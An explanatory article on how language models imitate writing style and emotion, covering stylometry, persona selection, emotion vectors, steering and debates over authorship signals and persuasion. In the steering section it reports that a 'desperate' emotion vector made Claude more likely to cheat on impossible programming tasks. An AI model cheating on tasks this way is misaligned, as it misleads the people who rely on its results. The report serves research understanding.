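# How language models imitate style and emotion, and what a text can still show about its author

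## What readers infer from style and tone

Readers use a text's style and tone to judge its author. Someone who opens a condolence letter reads that the sender is sorry, and also judges from the wording whether the sender wrote it personally, took trouble over it and feels what it expresses. These judgements rest on a rough knowledge of how people write when they care and when they don't. Large language models can write in almost any style a user asks for, including that of a sermon, a legal notice, a furious complaint or a condolence letter. This puts readers' judgements in doubt, though researchers disagree about how far.

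A language model gets its abilities from training on a very large collection of text. In the first stage, it repeatedly predicts the next word (strictly the next token, a word or part of one), and a training procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve the predictions. To write, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Post-training is further training that turns this general predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen texts, such as one novelist's books, and it also changes the weights. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged; the user adds instructions or sample passages to the input, and the model bases its predictions on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes models from products, which people often treat as the same thing. GPT-5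 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

### Style, register and tone

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad introduce register, the variety of language suited to a situation, with the example of "ok, see ya later", which nobody would write at the end of a textbook. They explain a register's features by their functions. In face-to-face conversation, people respond to each other and talk about their own lives, so "I", "you" and questions are very common. A news reporter addresses no one in particular and has less use for them.

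For Biber and Conrad, style reflects the aesthetic preferences of an author or period rather than serving a practical function. Studies of language models mostly use the word more loosely, for the recurring choices of words, grammar and punctuation in a text, as distinct from its content. Two reporters covering the same trial share a register, but one may write "whilst" where the other writes "while". Tone is the emotion or attitude that a text expresses, whether or not its author has it. For example, a calm solicitor can draft an angry letter to a landlord.

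### Persuasion and the borrowed tone

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* names three means of persuasion: the character of the speaker, the emotions of the audience, and the argument. An argument may be a deduction from things the audience already accepts, or it may rely on a parallel case. For example, a speaker might argue that Peisistratus asked for a bodyguard and then made himself a despot, so Dionysius, who is now asking for a bodyguard, is planning the same.

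Aristotle held that speakers persuade through character when the speech itself makes them seem credible, and he excluded whatever the audience thought of them beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Rhetoric* concludes that speakers must display practical intelligence, virtue and good will, but need not possess them. Even an outstandingly virtuous person must show that virtue in the speech for it to persuade. Emotion persuades by changing how people judge. A friendly juror sees a small offence, or none, where an angry juror sees a serious one. Aristotle defined anger as a response to an undeserved slight, so a speaker who wants to anger a jury must make its members believe that somebody has slighted them.

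Style can convey both character and emotion. In the third book of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle advised speakers to use the language of anger when they speak of outrage. People who have suffered an outrage talk angrily, so when a speaker talks angrily, his hearers conclude that he has suffered one and believe his story "whether it is so or not". Aristotle called this conclusion false, meaning that it does not follow. It has the same form as an inference he rejected earlier in the work, that a man who breathes fast must have a fever. Fast breathing is a fallible sign of fever because a man may breathe fast for other reasons.

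He also told speakers how to avoid getting caught. If the words are harsh, the voice and face should not be equally harsh, because an audience notices the artifice when every detail matches. So people have faked tone for at least as long as they have studied rhetoric. But a speaker had to learn the craft or pay someone who knew it, and risked performing badly. For someone with no real grievance, this was possible but often not worth the trouble.

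### Several inferences from one text

Readers tend to treat several questions as one: who wrote the text, how much effort it took, and what the writer believes, feels or intends. But the answer to one may not reveal the answers to the others. People know that a speechwriter wrote the president's speech, and they still hold the president to the opinions in it. A student who copies out another's essay by hand spends hours on it without doing any of the thinking. Someone who buys a condolence card with a printed verse may be grieving even though someone else wrote the words.

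Readers use contradictory clues to judge who wrote a text, or whether a person wrote it. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) compared the signs of AI writing that students listed with those that Wikipedia editors use. One student listed hedging and a lack of opinions as signs, but elsewhere described AI writing as "very direct". Another reported both extremely formal grammar and many grammatical errors. The study concludes that people rely heavily on context, meaning how they expect that kind of text to look in that place.

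Readers who think a book took little effort may also suspect that AI wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studied marketplace reviews to find what else reviewers complained about when they suspected AI. Shallow content showed the largest gap, at 0.90 standard deviations, followed by poor presentation at 0.78. The books carried no label. The study suggests that these readers had expected real expertise, found the book mass-produced, and concluded that AI was the reason. Readers might make the same inference about a formulaic book by a human and fail to suspect a well-edited one that AI helped to write.

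When a text expresses feelings, who wrote it can matter more to readers than how it is worded. Participants in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) rated texts and then learned that AI had written part of them. Some then thought the writer less sincere, even though the text was the same and they had liked it. One said of a letter of encouragement that was 30% AI-written, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice".

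### Signs and messages

In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two senses of the verb "mean" that help to explain this reaction. Spots on the skin mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. If the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. But the rings still meant that the bus was full even if the conductor made a mistake and it wasn't. The spots have natural meaning, which holds whatever anybody intends, while the rings have what Grice called nonnatural meaning, which depends on somebody's intention.

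Grice required that a speaker intend to produce a belief, want the audience to recognise that intention, and want that recognition to help produce the belief. A man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B meets only the first condition. He has not told the detective anything, and his plan works only if the detective fails to see his intention. Showing Mr X a photograph of his wife with another man also fails the test, because the photograph would have made him suspicious even if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene passes, because it gives Mr X a reason to believe anything only if he thinks the person who drew it was informing him and not just doodling.

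Frowning shows how similar the two kinds of meaning can be. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure. A deliberate frown can also make an onlooker believe that the person is displeased, but only if the onlooker thinks it is meant to convey displeasure.

A written apology usually contains both a message and signs of what the writer feels. The words "I am sorry" are a message. The sender openly intends the reader to believe in the regret, and the reader must decide whether to trust the sender. Halting sentences, or a detail that only a worried person would remember, are more like a spontaneous frown, and readers value them because they seem unplanned. A writer who adds them for effect is planting evidence, like the person in Grice's example who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder. Grice did not discuss writing aids, but his account suggests that a person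 who reads a model's draft of an apology, agrees with it and sends it can still mean every word as a message, although any halting sentences in the draft are no longer a sign of anything about the sender.

### How much a sign is worth

Outside Grice's strict sense, in which natural meaning guarantees the fact, most clues in a text are fallible, and some are much better than others. The likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it enters a simple rule that follows from Bayes' theorem:

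final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 are keen on this particular job and 700 are indifferent and applying everywhere. A letter tailored to the firm takes an evening to write, and 60% of the keen applicants write one, compared with 10% of the indifferent. The employer therefore receives tailored letters from 180 keen applicants and 70 indifferent ones. Before reading any letters, the employer should give each applicant a 30% chance of being keen. A tailored letter raises that chance to 72% (180 out of 250). In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio is 6 (60% divided by 10%), so the letter raises the odds from 3:7 to 18:7.

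Then a writing tool arrives that can tailor a letter in a minute, and 90% of the keen applicants and 75% of the indifferent ones send a tailored letter. The ratio between the two rates falls to 1.2. The employer receives 270 tailored letters from keen applicants and 525 from indifferent ones, so a tailored letter raises the chance that an applicant is keen from 30% to only 34%. The new letters may well be better written than the old ones, but a tailored letter is evidence of keenness only to the extent that keen applicants are more likely to send one.

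A missing letter is still about as informative as before. An applicant who sent no tailored letter had a 16% chance of being keen under the old rates and has a 15% chance under the new ones. But only 205 people now leave it out, down from 750, so the employer can rule out far fewer. Economists would call the old letter a costly signal, an act that is informative because it is harder for people who lack the quality it is meant to show.

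*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence on whether real readers weigh messages in anything like this way. The researchers gave 119 people a story about a neighbourhood event that went badly, followed by a message in which a friend called John either apologised or blamed the reader. Some participants saw a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of the message. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the warm rating by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 means that the message does not separate warm people from cold ones. The score is a likelihood ratio in another form. For example, a ratio of 6 becomes 6/7, or 0.86.

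The AI label made messages weaker evidence of the sender's warmth or coldness. An apology pointed more clearly to a warm sender when it had no label, and blame pointed more clearly to a cold one. In a second study, the label lowered ratings of the sender's warmth after thanks and apologies, but not after brags or blame. A general dislike of AI use should have lowered them in all four cases. The first study had only about 30 people in each group, all judging an imaginary friend, and ChatGPT wrote all the messages, including the unlabeled ones. Its nine-point ratings measure how strong readers think the evidence is, but the actual strength depends on how warm and cold people use AI, which the ratings don't measure.

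### Stylometry and the Federalist Papers

Research on identifying who wrote a text is much older. Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, and its classic case is the Federalist Papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both had a claim to the same twelve essays. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to determine who wrote them by counting words.

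Sentence length could not separate the two men, since Hamilton's sentences in the undisputed papers averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Words such as "war" were risky evidence of authorship because their frequency depends on the topic. Function words, the small words that hold sentences together, occur at a steadier rate whatever the subject. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison used it about once in six thousand.

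Each word supplies a likelihood ratio. In one of Mosteller and Wallace's illustrations, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times. If the word appears four times in a 2,000-word paper, that count is about ten times as probable if Madison wrote it. A historian who began almost certain of Hamilton, at 999 to 1, should lower those odds to about 100 to 1. One word isn't enough to identify the author, but where words vary independently their ratios multiply, and the final analysis used thirty words. Mosteller and Wallace checked the method on 98 papers and extracts of known authorship, and their main calculation favored the correct author every time. It then favored Madison for all twelve disputed papers. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, at 80 to 1 after they had reduced the odds to allow for known sources of exaggeration. Very common words, such as "of", "to"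 and "by", contributed more evidence than the rare ones.

Identifying the writer of an essay did not reveal what he thought. According to Mosteller and Wallace, Hamilton and Madison were probably slow to claim their essays because the arguments sometimes opposed positions each man later took.

Mosteller and Wallace also did not take their largest odds at face value. Odds of millions to one hold only if either Hamilton or Madison wrote each paper independently, with roughly his usual habits. The odds don't account for what they called "outrageous events", such as Hamilton writing a paper and Madison heavily revising it. They thought this unlikely, partly because Madison would have had to change so many small words. Later methods often replace the selected words with a style embedding, a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts by the same author get similar numbers, but these methods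 still depend on authors keeping roughly to their usual habits. A language model can revise every sentence of a draft in seconds, including the small words, so heavy revision of an author's draft is no longer unlikely.

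## How a language model produces a requested style or emotion

Mosteller and Wallace used the words of an essay to work out which of two men had written it. A language model has to do something similar whenever it predicts a word, because the next word depends on who is writing. After "The room was" in a hotel review, a happy guest will probably write "lovely" and an angry one "filthy". The model has only the review so far to infer the guest's mood from, but that is often enough.

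The calculation is a version of the odds rule. Suppose that angry guests write 20% of hotel reviews, and that after "The room was" an angry guest writes "filthy" 10% of the time and a contented guest 0.1% of the time. With no other information, the chance of "filthy" is about 2%. Now suppose the review opened with "I complained to the front desk four times", a sentence 16 times as likely to come from an angry guest. The odds that the guest is angry rise from 1:4 to 4:1, which is 80%, and the chance of "filthy" rises to about 8%. In general:

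chance of the next word = the sum, over every kind of writer, of (chance that this kind wrote the text so far) × (chance that this kind uses the word next)

A language model learns to do this sum in training rather than being programmed to do it. Training adjusts the weights towards better predictions, and a model that ignored the writer would predict worse on texts like this one. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about emotion. A frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that represents these states can predict the text better.

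Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a certain set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed all the statements in both sets, including those that contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them, without labelling the authors. A simple classifier that read the trained network's internal activity at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for the first type, the network wrote that type's statements 89% of the time.

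The network had no consistent beliefs across articles, but it could keep to one author's beliefs within an article. Real writers are much harder to sort by their beliefs, but inferring those beliefs still helps a model predict what they will write. Andreas points out that to continue a text that begins by giving the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model needs some estimate of what else its author would believe.

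### Eight models of eight novelists

If a writer's habits affect which word comes next, a model trained on one writer should predict that writer's text better than anyone else's. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this at Dartmouth College in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, using eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. For each novelist, they trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on 643,041 tokens of that writer's books, leaving one book out of the training data.

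The researchers scored the models by their loss, which is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next). A lower loss means better prediction. They stopped training each model when its loss on its own author reached 3.0, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in twenty. They repeated the procedure ten times with different random choices of books and passages, and each time the model of the unseen book's author had the lowest loss on that book.

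Some of this success could come from subject matter, as a writer of sea stories will keep mentioning ships. The researchers therefore retrained the models on altered texts. The models still reliably identified six of the eight authors when every function word was blanked out, five when only the function words were left, and three when only the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech was left. So what distinguishes an author lies partly in the content words and partly in the function words that Mosteller and Wallace counted, and the full text did better than either alone. The publisher had credited the fifteenth Oz book to L. Frank Baum, but the method favoured Ruth Plumly Thompson, whom scholars already accept as its author.

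The result shows that training on next-word prediction alone is enough to capture a writer's habits. However, telling eight famous novelists apart is an easy test, and Twain's model needed far more training than the others before it could clearly distinguish his writing.

### Selecting a writer

Each Dartmouth model could write like only one person. A general model is trained on the work of many people, so anyone who wants a particular style needs a way to select it.

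Researchers accidentally found an early way to control the sentiment of generated text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of the network's 4,096 internal units tracked whether the review was favourable, although nobody had given the network the star ratings. That unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 together. When the researchers held the unit at its positive extreme, the network wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" It wrote complaints when they held the unit at its negative extreme, though some still contained a cheerful sentence.

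Two years later, in *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) built the selection into training. They put a control code, a label for the source, at the front of the text, so that the model learned what usually follows each label. Given the opening "A knife" and the code for horror, the model wrote about a scream and a weeping spider. With the code for reviews, it continued "is a tool and this one does the job well". The developers had chosen most of the codes in advance. Training used 140 gigabytes of text and took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised chips.

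A prompt steers a model's output as a control code does, but it isn't limited to a fixed list of labels. An instruction such as "write this as a parish newsletter" will probably be followed by a parish newsletter, so it changes which continuations are probable. Sample passages work the same way because they are evidence about who is writing.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this account into a formula and tested it. They showed models up to 128 sample exchanges in which the answers fitted a particular persona, such as a narcissist, then asked the models whether they would say certain statements. Their formula applies the odds rule, treating the examples as evidence for the persona, and it predicts a sudden switch. If a persona starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and the examples multiply those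 odds by 10, the model still adopts it only about 1% of the time. Multiplying the odds by 100 raises this to 9%, by 1,000 to 50% and by 10,000 to 91%. As predicted, the models' answers changed little at first, then rapidly, then levelled off. Each further example counted for somewhat less than the one before. The fitted formula's predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the models' answers. These were fairly small models giving yes-or-no answers, so the formula may not fit something as loosely defined as literary style so closely. It does explain why one sample paragraph can fail to shift a model's style and several can succeed.

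### Where the default style comes from

A plain question gives almost no evidence about which writer the user wants. A model that had only learned to predict text might continue with another question, or with a sarcastic reply from a forum. Post-training prevents this by training the model to write the responses of one character, a helpful assistant. In the odds formula, this gives the assistant such high prior odds over every other writer that the model writes in the assistant's usual style, the default style, unless the prompt gives strong evidence for someone else.

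In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters in the first stage of training, and that post-training brings out one of them and refines it. On this theory, developers start from an existing type of character, and some of its traits carry over to the assistant whether or not anyone asked for them. In a short companion post, *persona selection model*, Anthropic concedes that it trains its assistant, Claude, to respond warmly, but argues that human-like behaviour is the default and that it would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

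### Building an emotion vector

The sentiment unit of 2017 was a single number, but in larger models a concept usually involves many numbers. As a model processes a token, it represents the token as a list of thousands of numbers, called its activity. Each layer revises this list in turn, and the last layer yields a prediction. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for angry text lie, on average, to one side of the points for other text, the direction from the other points to the angry ones is an emotion vector.

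Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic built such vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the company's leading models. They began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a student whose scholarship application fails, which produced more than 200,000 stories in all. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about a nervous athlete conveyed the emotion through details such as sweaty palms and pacing outside the coach's office.

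The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity. They averaged over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all the stories for one emotion. From this they subtracted the average across all the emotions, which cancels whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of English fiction:

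emotion vector = average activity for this emotion − average activity across all emotions

Some variation unrelated to emotion remained. To remove it, the team recorded the model's activity on dialogues with no emotional content, found the main directions that together accounted for half of the variance in that activity, and took those directions out of every emotion vector. This made the readings less noisy but did not change the main findings.

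Claude wrote the stories, so the vectors could reflect its stock ideas of how a nervous or grieving person behaves. The researchers read a sample of the stories to confirm that they contained the intended emotions, but acknowledge that some of the dataset's flaws probably remain in the vectors. The vectors therefore needed testing on other kinds of text.

### Checking what the vectors represent

In one test, Sofroniew and colleagues used twelve user messages that each implied an emotion without naming it. One user's daughter had just taken her first steps, and another's dog had died that morning. The vector for the implied emotion generally responded most strongly. The "loving" vector responded to all twelve messages, probably because Claude tends to answer personal news with sympathy.

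A vector's activity might still depend on words like "died" and not on the situation. To test this, the researchers wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a common painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the dose rose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active. The difference was small in the early layers and large in the later ones, after the model had combined the number with the rest of the message.

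The vectors differed most along a direction that ran from fear and panic to joy, which matched valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Another direction matched arousal, which separates intense emotions such as outrage from quiet ones such as nostalgia. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the model's positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. The researchers treat this result only as a sanity check, since they expected that a much simpler program might find a similar arrangement in the emotion words themselves.

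Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, found a similar arrangement using a different method. They stopped a model after each sentence of a story and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. In one story the hero falls into a hole, finds scared creatures trapped there and rescues them, and the happiness rating dropped and recovered accordingly. They could predict these ratings from the model's activity while it processed the story, before they asked it about emotions. Emotions that were close together in the ratings were also close together in the activity (a correlation of 0.92). So the model has an estimate of the story's mood at each sentence, and can use it to choose the next sentence.

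A good reply to a furious customer should not itself be furious. To see how Claude keeps the two speakers' emotions apart, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant were assigned emotions independently, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They then built one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. For any given emotion, the two vectors were nearly at right angles, so the model can represent one speaker's anger with little effect on its representation of the other's calm. The same two sets of vectors applied whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and also when the researchers renamed them "Person 1" and "Person 2".

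The model therefore seems to use the same emotion vectors for the assistant, the user and a character in a novel, with no special set for the assistant. The team also did not find a lasting mood. The vectors track whatever emotion is relevant to the words immediately ahead, and a classifier that the team trained to detect a speaker's underlying state gave messy results on ordinary documents. A steady tone over a long reply may come from the model repeatedly computing the same emotion from the earlier text.

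The researchers also used the vectors to compare Claude before and after post-training. Afterwards, the vectors for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active, and those for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" were less active. The shift was similar for neutral and distressing questions (a correlation of 0.90), which suggests that post-training made the assistant more subdued in general, not only when the subject was sad.

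### Steering

If a vector represents an emotion, adding it to the model's activity should produce that emotion in the text. This is called steering:

new activity = old activity + strength × vector

Suppose the activity is just two numbers, (3, 4), and the vector for anger is (0, 1). Steering with a strength of 0.5 gives (3, 4.5). The later layers then use the altered numbers, as if the preceding text had been angrier. A negative strength steers the model away from the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues express strength as a fraction of the activity's usual size, and they found that 5% or 10% was often enough for a marked effect. Steering with the "desperate" vector also made Claude more likely to cheat on impossible programming tasks, so an emotion vector affects what the model does as well as how it writes.

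The same method works for personas. To compute a vector for each persona, Bigelow and colleagues took the model's average activity on examples that fit the persona and subtracted its average activity on contrasting examples. In their formula, steering with this vector changes the odds of the persona before the model has seen any examples. If steering multiplies those odds by ten, the prompt needs to supply only a tenth of the likelihood ratio to reach the point where the model switches. Researchers had already used similar "style vectors" in 2024 to change the style of a model's output.

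In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that produce an emotion vector. They worked mainly with a small Llama model and six emotions. They gave it everyday events, such as a manager's response to a weekly report, and told it to reply with one of the emotions, such as anger or sadness. They extracted vectors from the model's activity and traced them back to neurons and to attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. Switching off two to four of the most important neurons in each layer had most of the effect of switching off 128, while switching off random neurons did almost nothing. The neurons for different emotions hardly overlapped, but the emotions shared many of their attention heads. The researchers call the set of neurons and heads for each emotion an emotion circuit.

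They then compared three ways of producing the six emotions in replies to 480 new events, with 2,880 replies for each method. A one-line instruction succeeded 98.96% of the time, ordinary steering 91.22%, and direct adjustment of the circuits 99.65%. Steering did worst on surprise, at 68%. Adjusting the circuits failed 10 times and the instruction failed 30 times, a gap small enough that it could depend on the judge, which was another language model, with manual checks. The more important result is that adjusting a few components, with no mention of emotion in the prompt, worked at least as well as asking for the emotion.

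Steering was much less reliable on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. It produced happiness and surprise more than 92% of the time, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust less than 5% of the time, although the model expressed all six when told to. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training blocks negative emotions when the model is steered towards them. They did not test that explanation, and their vectors or settings may have been poorly suited to the model.

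### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering compared

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The input | The weights | The activity while the model runs |
| What it needs | An instruction or sample passages | A collection of texts in the desired style, and the means to train the model | Example texts for computing a vector, and access to the model's activity |
| Cost beforehand | Minutes of a user's time | A training run | Computing the vector and finding a workable strength |
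| Cost per reply | The model processes the prompt each time | Little or nothing extra | Almost nothing extra |
| How to undo it | Delete the instruction | Go back to the old weights | Set the strength to zero |

Fine-tuning suits a style that is hard to describe and that someone wants to use repeatedly. An instruction to write like a certain novelist can only select habits the model has already learned, but fine-tuning on the novelist's books can teach it new ones. Fine-tuning requires far less training than building a model like CTRL from scratch, because it starts with a model that can already write. However, someone must collect suitable texts, and the training can also change the model in unintended ways.

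Steering is the easiest method to adjust by degrees, because its strength is a number. A researcher can make a model's replies gradually more nervous without mentioning nervousness in the prompt. Steering has no effect if the strength is too low, and it can disrupt the model's reasoning if the strength is too high. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which developers of closed commercial models do not normally give to customers. Anyone with some programming skill and the necessary hardware can steer a model whose weights are free to download.

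Most people who want a different tone use prompting, which works nearly as well as other methods for the basic emotions. Wang and colleagues got an angry reply every time on the new events with the instruction "Always reply in anger" and a two-sentence limit.

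## Four views of what this ability changes

A language model can now write an angry, tender or solemn letter from a one-line instruction. Researchers and philosophers are having two separate arguments about what follows from this. In the first, about evidence, some hold that writing has lost its value as a signal, while others hold that imitation leaves traces an expert can find. In the second, about influence, some hold that information moves people more than style does, while others think a speaker's voice, warmth and apparent identity matter most.

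### Writing has lost its value as a signal

The fullest case for this view is the Stanford Humanities Center's *When Clarity Starts to Sound Like AI, Democracy Is in Trouble*, an essay by a university teacher. It starts from the old assumption that if prose looked clear, someone had done the thinking. Models now give anyone the outward features of clear prose, such as smooth pacing, tidy paragraphs and predictable transitions, and producing a text takes less effort than reading it. A careful-looking email may come from an hour's thought or a few seconds of computing, and the reader can't tell which from its style.

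So far this shows only that one sign has failed. The essay argues that writers can't replace it with another, such as wit, roughness or raw emotion, because a model can learn any stylistic signal that enough people share for it to work in public. That leaves private cues, which work only among people who already recognise them, and only for a while. The worry about democracy follows from this. Plain prose let people with no connections get a hearing, because strangers could check their reasons without knowing them. Outsiders lose that chance if readers first ask whether a writer sounds like one of them.

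The teacher had run a piece of original writing through GPTZero, a tool for detecting AI text. GPTZero labeled it "AI-generated", partly because its structure was simple. The teacher then used the site's "humanizing" feature, which made the piece chattier and its meaning less clear, and GPTZero rated the new version as entirely human. This is one text and one detector, but it shows how easily software can add the roughness that writers might use to prove they are human.

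Robbins and Blundell (2025), in *Losing Our Voice?*, extend the argument from clarity to sincerity. Someone who receives a love letter can now reasonably wonder whether a model wrote it. They argue that this distrust lowers the worth of honest letters too, much as perfect fakes would lower the price of a luxury product. Honest writers can't prevent this by avoiding AI, because readers can't know that they avoided it. People who expect their own poems to look poor beside a model's may also stop writing them. *The End of Writing as We Know It?* likewise argues that effortless text lowers the social value of writing, but leaves open how much people will use AI in everyday interactions.

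The Stanford essay concedes that getting truly clear writing from a model takes real effort, and that AI prose often seems clear until the reader looks for the idea and finds none. Robbins and Blundell accept that imperfect human work may gain value for a time, as homemade biscuits did when factory-made ones became common, though they expect students to learn to ask a model to include mistakes too. They also note that prompting, checking and editing are work, so someone who used a model may still have made an effort.

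The concession about missing ideas weakens this view the most. If a reader can still discover that there is no idea behind the prose, the text still provides evidence, though finding it takes closer reading. The view is therefore strongest for texts that nobody reads closely or that have little content to check, such as a thank-you note. It also goes too far if it treats a signal as worthless because it is easy to produce, since keen applicants may still send tailored letters somewhat more often than indifferent ones.

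The essay proposes a "public handshake" rather than a way to make style reliable evidence of authorship again. The handshake is modelled on how a browser verifies its connection to a website when neither has reason to trust the other. Shared rules, built into the systems people already use, would show that a text came from a process that made it hard to hand the thinking over to AI. The rules would vary with the setting. AI translation may be harmless in scientific work, but in a language class it replaces the skill the teacher wants to assess.

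### Imitation leaves traces

Forensic linguists, who analyse language for legal cases, have more faith in style. Their reasoning, set out in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025), is that each person has an idiolect, a personal way of using language, made distinctive by a combination of choices that are unremarkable one by one. For example, twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", together linked the manifesto of the Unabomber, an American serial bomber, to Ted Kaczynski's writings.

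Mikros uses a theory by the linguist Andrea Nini to explain why such combinations differ. In this theory, people store language in ready-made chunks and produce them automatically. Because everyone's experience of language is different, no two people have quite the same stock of chunks. The theory also suggests why an idiolect is hard to fake. Writers are mostly unaware of their automatic habits, so nobody can just list them in a prompt, and a model has to infer them from samples.

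The argument also depends on models having writing habits of their own. According to Mikros, their default writing tends towards the average and has more standardised grammar than human writing. To imitate someone, a model therefore has to drop its own habits as well as pick up that person's. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave several models product reviews by one person and asked for a new review in the same style. Most of the models kept a recognisable style of their own. The one that seemed to imitate best had copied many phrases from the samples, even when told not to. Gupta and Ishihara conclude that a high similarity score doesn't prove imitation unless researchers also check for copying.

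Readers may miss differences that a measurement would find. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare this to a forged Dalí, which differs from a real one even if a particular viewer can't see how. They studied ChatGPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so their general point holds up better than the particular traits they found.

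People who call imitation shallow may mean different things. Stylometry detects imitation through the small words that writers hardly notice. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) suggests almost the reverse, that models may reproduce an author's surface patterns but have more trouble with thematic coherence and rhetorical strategy. A future model could match an author's small words but not their way of arguing, or vice versa.

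These researchers' concessions are mostly about who can find the traces, and for how long. Gupta and Ishihara accept that a text that fails to fool an attribution program can still deceive its recipient. They did not test determined attackers who revise a text until it passes, and they call their results a snapshot. Mikros acknowledges that newer models write more like people. He also reports that AI detectors too often misclassify writing by non-native English speakers as AI-generated, and that people can evade detection with tricks such as swapping letters for lookalike characters. He still holds that language reveals information about its producer, but the producer may now be a chain of people and machines.

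These two views differ on what a text proves, but they are partly compatible. Traces of a model show only that a model helped to write the text, and the Stanford essay points out that even a perfect detector would not reveal whether a person understood the ideas they passed on. A forensic linguist can agree that ordinary readers have lost a signal they used to rely on. The main disagreement is over how long models will be unable to imitate a personal style. The essay predicts that private cues will last only a short time, whereas Mikros thinks a writer's deeper habits are relatively resistant to mimicry, at least for now.

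### Information persuades more than style

The ability to imitate style matters less if style isn't what changes people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models argue with people in Britain about political issues, using strategies such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, and tailoring the argument to the individual added little.

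A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including champion debaters. AI was more persuasive, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The argument from these results is that people move towards the side that gives them more checkable claims, and that a model can produce such claims far faster than a person can. If so, its advantage lies more in volume than in eloquence or charm.

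If that is right, people who fear that models will persuade through eloquence are worried about the wrong thing, though there may still be reason for concern. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In the 2026 study, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and listeners were poor at telling them apart. "Information" in this argument therefore means anything that sounds like a fact. The researchers conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the models than on audiences.

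Simon and Altay (2025) are much calmer, arguing in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it in 2024. *Misinformation reloaded?*, an earlier commentary, likewise called fears about the quantity, quality and personalization of AI misinformation overblown. Simon gives some reasons in Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. Political views are hard to shift, people are sceptical of political messages in general, and a message has to compete for scarce attention before it can persuade anyone. Neither better prose nor more facts would do much about these obstacles, so Simon and Altay's argument counts against large effects of any kind and gives no particular reason to think information matters more than style.

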